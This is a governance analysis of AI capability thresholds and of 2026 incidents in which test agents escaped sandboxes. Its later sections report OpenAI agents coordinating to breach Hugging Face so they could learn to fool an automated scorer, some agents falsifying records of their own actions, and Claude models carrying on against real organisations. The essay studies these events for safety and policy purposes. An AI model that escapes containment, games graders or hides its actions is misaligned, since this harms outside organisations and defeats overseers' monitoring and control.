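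Anthropic released its model more cautiously than OpenAI, although only OpenAI had a cyber threshold. The threshold did make OpenAI's conduct easier to check, because anyone could read the definition of High beforehand, compare it with the test results and see whether safeguards followed. Anthropic's restriction depended on its own judgement, and its policy had no such threshold to determine when the restriction could end. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which the article describes as essentially Mythos with guardrails.

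Anterola and colleagues argue that a common threshold would have triggered safeguards for both models. That seems right, but the required safeguards might have been lighter than the ones Anthropic chose. A common minimum would matter most for a company less cautious than OpenAI or Anthropic. A single comparison also can't show what OpenAI would have done without its threshold, or what Anthropic would have done with one.

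OpenAI's next threshold, "Critical", soon had larger effects. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. In August 2026, after preliminary tests of a coming model, Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached this threshold. The company stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level.

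OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the threshold and a security breach by the company's own AI agents as causes. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI was by then rewriting its framework, so both companies changed their rules as their models approached or reached the limits.

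### The first complete attack as a trigger

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues proposed a minimum standard that every company could share. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed the whole simulated attack within a fixed budget and a number of attempts set in advance. They chose the first success over a rate such as 5% because any particular rate would need to be justified, whereas no model before 2026 had completed the attack. They say this trigger would remain valid even if their estimate of the dollar harm from such models were wrong.

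They require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. But with their method, the lower end is above zero after any success (for one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25%), so a single success is still the trigger.

A single success is still good evidence that a model *can* complete the attack, provided it didn't cheat. Repeated failures are weaker evidence that it can't. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, and an 8% chance of failing 50 times. The number of attempts therefore determines how capable a model has to be before it usually triggers the rule, and someone has to justify that number instead of the success rate.

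The proposal avoids probabilities of harm, but the test's designers still assumed a pathway to harm, in which an intruder breaks into a company's network and takes it over in 32 steps. A model that is poor at this could still be dangerous if used by people who send fraudulent emails.

Two models had met the proposal's condition by the time it appeared. Anterola and colleagues want further thresholds for finding software flaws without human help and for breaking into well-defended systems, but don't give values. They note that a group of cooperating AI agents had already found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. A regulator who adopted only the first threshold would treat models that barely complete the attack the same as far more capable ones.

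### Progress that breaks its trend

Anterola and colleagues take a different approach to AI systems that do AI research. Such systems could speed up progress so much that new dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them. This has no precedent, and they don't think anyone can model the pathways to harm yet. They would instead measure whether a company's progress has departed from its past trend.

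The measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The threshold is reached when a company's newest models are improving at least five times as fast as its earlier models did, over at least three months.

They tried this on Mythos Preview, using scores they read from a chart in its system card. Anthropic calculates these scores from its own selection of benchmarks. The score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, a rate of 43.6 points a year. That is about 2.7 times the earlier rate of 16.4 points a year, between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the ratio to reach five, Mythos Preview would have had to gain 30 points instead of 16.

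The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI's framework, whereas Anthropic's test is a sustained doubling of the rate of progress, defined as two years' progress in one year. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate.

The two tests can require the same amount of extra progress. A year at double speed adds 12 months of progress, and so do three months at five times the speed, since (5 − 1) × 3 = 12. By this measure, Mythos Preview added roughly seven months. Its pace was above double for more than four months, so if Anthropic had expected that pace to last, the result of its test would have depended on what caused the speedup.

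Anthropic counts a doubling only if automation plausibly explains much of it and further acceleration seems likely. Since July 2026, the pace must also be double the fastest pace the company has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Anthropic added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anterola and colleagues think faster progress deserves attention whatever its cause, because it leaves defenders less time. Their rule is easier to apply, since nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI.

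Anthropic has struggled with the question for some time. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but it concedes that the decision took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

The trend test also has weaknesses. It is backward-looking, because a model's score reflects research done before that model could help. In this example, the earlier rate depends on only two models. A company can also lower its ratio by delaying a release. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview six months later with the same score, the ratio would have been about 1.1. Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors may have to measure models before release.

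*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the government track capabilities with a single index, including some private benchmarks so that companies can't train for them. Another proposal, which doesn't need a score, would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. An auditor can check a date more easily than an ability, but nine months of progress could be small or very large. The paper treats both measures as imperfect proxies for risk.

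### A classified benchmark

The US government chose a capability threshold that the public can't see. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

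Crossing the threshold does not create a duty. Developers may ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, they may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order says it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for new models.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train for the test, and avoids telling attackers which abilities worry the NSA most. But it gives up much of what makes thresholds attractive, because developers can't work out for themselves whether a model is covered and outsiders can't check that the government treats companies alike. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers, which helps developers but still leaves outsiders unable to check for equal treatment.

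By the end of June the government had not published the framework's procedures, standards or definitions, according to Mondaq. But on 12 June the government had used other powers to impose export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could get round Fable 5's guardrails. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to block foreign users. Anthropic couldn't separate them from Americans in time, so it switched the models off worldwide. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

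## Whether either approach anticipated the AI incidents of 2026

Companies test AI models for dangerous abilities so they can add safeguards before release. In 2026, some models broke into outside organisations during these tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have described such incidents in enough detail to assess whether a list of pathways or a threshold had prepared anyone for them.

### Tests that reached outside companies

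In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of this to an internal research model it never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

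Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack as a hunt for the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most already had the right answer but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, so the break-in did not improve any agent's score.

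OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had set up the tests with Irregular, a company that builds such evaluations. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

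Claude at first treated real systems as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was real and carried on in all four of its runs. Claude Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation and published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

### How closely a warning has to match

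Whether anyone had described these pathways beforehand depends on how detailed the description must be. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites METR's finding, from a few months earlier, that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 15 April 2025 had gone further, warning of models that could bypass safeguards "such as sandboxing or monitoring services". Neither organisation ranks the warnings by detail, so the grading in the table is an interpretation.

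| Description of the Hugging Face breach | Earlier warning |
|---|---|
| An AI system breaks the rules to complete a task | METR, a few months earlier |
| An AI system gets round the controls that confine it | OpenAI, April 2025 |
| A model under test breaks into an outside company | No clear match |
| Agents that should work alone find each other and attack a company for clues about their scoring | No clear match |

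A search of every earlier warning might find a match for the third row, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated document apparently online by late May 2026, comes close. It lists "evading the controls of a model developer" as a form of losing control, along with autonomous conduct that would be theft if a person did it, but doesn't connect either to a test. The 2025 framework also mentioned attacks on "OpenAI infrastructure", and on 19 July agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI had therefore foreseen an attack on itself more precisely than one on Hugging Face.

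A warning should count as having anticipated an incident if it was specific enough to show which safeguard to use. The warning in the second row meets this standard, because a company that worries about agents getting out of a sandbox can monitor what they do inside it without knowing what they would attack. This standard is more useful than accepting a warning as general as the first row, which would make almost any misbehaviour by an AI model count as foreseen, or requiring the detail in the last row, which would rule out every incident because no two breaches share every detail.

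OpenAI had such a safeguard in monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran them on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already welcomed the 2025 version's attention to misbehaviour during internal use, but judged the proposed safeguards inadequate.

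There is less evidence on whether Anthropic's incidents were anticipated. The company cites no earlier document that described them. It writes that a test with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk" and that it must change how it models such threats. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic had given this route to harm little attention in its earlier threat models.

The two companies' incidents are alike in the third row but differ in their causes. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, while Claude used a connection that someone had left open. Repairing the flaw would have stopped only OpenAI's agents, but monitoring the runs as they happened could have stopped both.

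The quantitative pathway models anticipated the incidents less well than the general warnings did. SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios all begin with human attackers, and the estimate of $67.9 billion a year counted extra attempts by criminals. Neither included attacks that no person had ordered. Both were meant to model misuse, so this was a limit of scope rather than a mistake. But a government that treated either result as the whole cyber risk of AI would have left out the kind of attack that happened in July.

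### Whether the models had crossed a threshold

OpenAI had classified GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, the lower of its two levels. The public record does not show whether OpenAI had classified the internal research model before the tests began.

Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that several safety experts thought the breach itself showed that the models had reached Critical. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, agreed on a plain reading but thought this could be disputed. One of the two definitions of Critical requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the flaws in this case qualified. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the classification.

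The other definition covers a model that can carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. OpenAI used similar wording in August, when it wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". OpenAI could reply that the definition concerns what a model can do, whereas here hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries and, METR found, reached milestones none of them could have reached alone. If that reply is right, the definition has a gap, because a company that tests agents one at a time could place a model below a threshold that a group of its copies would cross. OpenAI has made neither comparison itself.

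OpenAI can apply its highest threshold before release, as it did with Astra in August. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for the Claude models to cross.

### Whether the duties applied during testing

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the High level needs security controls during development, safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, and safeguards against its own misbehaviour for "large-scale internal deployment". At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development and halt further work until it has specified them. If OpenAI had declared the Critical level before July, these requirements would therefore have covered the tests.

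At the High level, the answer depends on whether tens of thousands of agents taking a test count as a large-scale internal deployment, which the framework's table of duties doesn't settle. In February, critics accused OpenAI of omitting the same safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that the duty applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do. The agents in July reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could hardly give that answer again, but it could still argue that a test isn't a deployment.

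However a threshold on measured capability is worded, its duties begin only after a test reveals a dangerous ability, so they can't make that first test safe. Both companies had also switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. A company in that position has to rely on containment built before it knows how capable the model is.

A compute threshold avoids this problem, because a developer knows before training how much compute a model will use. It is unclear whether such a threshold would have covered the model that led the attack, because OpenAI describes it only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

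Developers can also use an earlier model to set a capability threshold. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These duties apply before release, and they work against routes to harm that nobody has listed. However, OpenAI must still guess, before the first test, whether a new model is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

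### Laws written around release

Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that European rules mostly don't apply to incidents like these. In his reading, the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk generally don't cover internal research models or testing before a model reaches the market.

This argument fits OpenAI's research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, although the agents in the test ran it with reduced safeguards. OpenAI also reads its obligations a little more broadly. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with European and Californian law, applies "in some cases" to internal use, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. The rules may therefore cover some testing, but companies have a good deal of discretion in deciding which cases count.

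American state laws on reporting incidents have a similar gap. Arnold and Llerena examine the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as an injury or $1 billion of damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach met all these conditions. They also object that officials often can't know whether a model was deceptive without the information a report would give them.

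Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, and later findings strengthen the case that the breach was reportable. METR found agents researching how to falsify records of their own actions, and in places doing so, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI replies, in effect, that the targets were automated graders and that there is little evidence the agents tried to fool human reviewers. But the agents thought of the grader as their developer's check on them. OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI, which makes it harder to deny that the risk of catastrophe was higher than people had thought.

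One reason to be cautious about regulating tests is that a company can avoid reports by testing less if only companies that test thoroughly have to report what goes wrong. Arnold and Llerena would address this by requiring a minimum standard of assessment and periodic reports on unreleased models, and by letting companies submit some reports anonymously.

### Hindsight

A reader who knows about the breach can search a long document for a sentence that fits it. Suppose a company lists 20 pathways, each with an independent 10% chance of occurring in a given year. The chance that at least one occurs that year is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so the company could probably claim a successful warning even if it had no particular insight. A fair assessment of OpenAI's framework would also count the dangers it listed that have not appeared.

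The events of May and June are better evidence, because OpenAI did not need to forecast them. Agents in training were leaving each other messages by mid-May and had reached the internet by 26 May, and one OpenAI team saw some of this at about that time. On 27 June an alert led staff to a test in which agents were using a message board, and the staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI cut off the agents' access on 5 July, made repairs, and restarted the tests two days later. The leaders in charge of the response did not know how important the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

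By July, the first half of the pathway had already happened inside OpenAI, but the company lacked a way to get that information to the people who could stop the tests. Even so, the alerts look clearer in hindsight, and OpenAI has not said how many similar ones turned out to be harmless. Its estimate that monitors would have caught the agents also benefits from hindsight, because it concerns the monitors in use in August, after OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods with what it learned from the breach. The monitors available in early July might have done worse.

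One of the outside investigators, a specialist in these risks, called the incident "absolutely wild" in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. This suggests that the general warnings had not made the event seem likely even to people who knew them well.

### What the companies chose to examine

Almost everything known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at the company and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the incidents during training and the company's own response. It could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say no redaction affected their conclusions except where they note it. METR wants future investigations to trace misconduct to its causes in training, according to The Decoder's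 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but the company did not search its tests for incidents until after Hugging Face's discovery had led to OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Other companies that have not searched their own tests could therefore have had several incidents without reporting any.

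Anthropic's count is the beginning of an accident record. Six runs in 141,006 is a rate of about one in 23,500, or one separate incident per 47,000 runs. But the runs are not equally dangerous, and newer models may behave differently, so the rate is a poor forecast for other companies or for Anthropic's next model.

The breach caused little harm by the frameworks' standards. Arnold and Llerena describe limited financial losses and no injuries, whereas OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A pathway model built to estimate only severe harm could have omitted the breach and still been accurate within that scope. However, the agents had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and used it to pursue a test score. Agents with the same access and a destructive aim could have done far more damage, but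 the incident cannot be used to estimate how likely such an aim is.
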